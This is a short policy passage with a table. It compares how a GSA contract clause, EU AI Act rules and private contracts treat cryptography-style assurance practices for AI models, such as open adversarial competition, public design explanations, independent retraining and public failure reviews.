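The GSA clause and the AI Act rely mainly on documents, notices and the power to withdraw a product. They give officials some of the information that cryptographers use to judge a design, but give outsiders much less. In the table below, "permitted" means that a buyer or assessor may use the practice but does not have to. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

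| Practice | GSA clause | EU rules | Private contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition in which outsiders attack published submissions | Absent. The government may run its own tests, but rivals get no access | Absent | Permitted. A buyer can limit a contest to models with published weights |
| Public explanation of design choices | Absent. Suppliers give some documents to the government on request | Partly required. Developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their data; high-risk suppliers explain their choices in a file for regulators | Permitted, if the supplier agrees to disclose them |
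| Independent implementation or repeated training | Permitted. Fully open models get an exception from some rules, but nobody has to retrain them | Permitted. Notified bodies can run more tests, but need not repeat the training | Permitted for fully open models, and for others if the supplier agrees |
| Public review after a failure | Absent. Contractors report material violations to the government within 72 hours | Absent. High-risk suppliers must investigate serious incidents and report them to regulators | Permitted. A contract can require an outside investigation and a published report |
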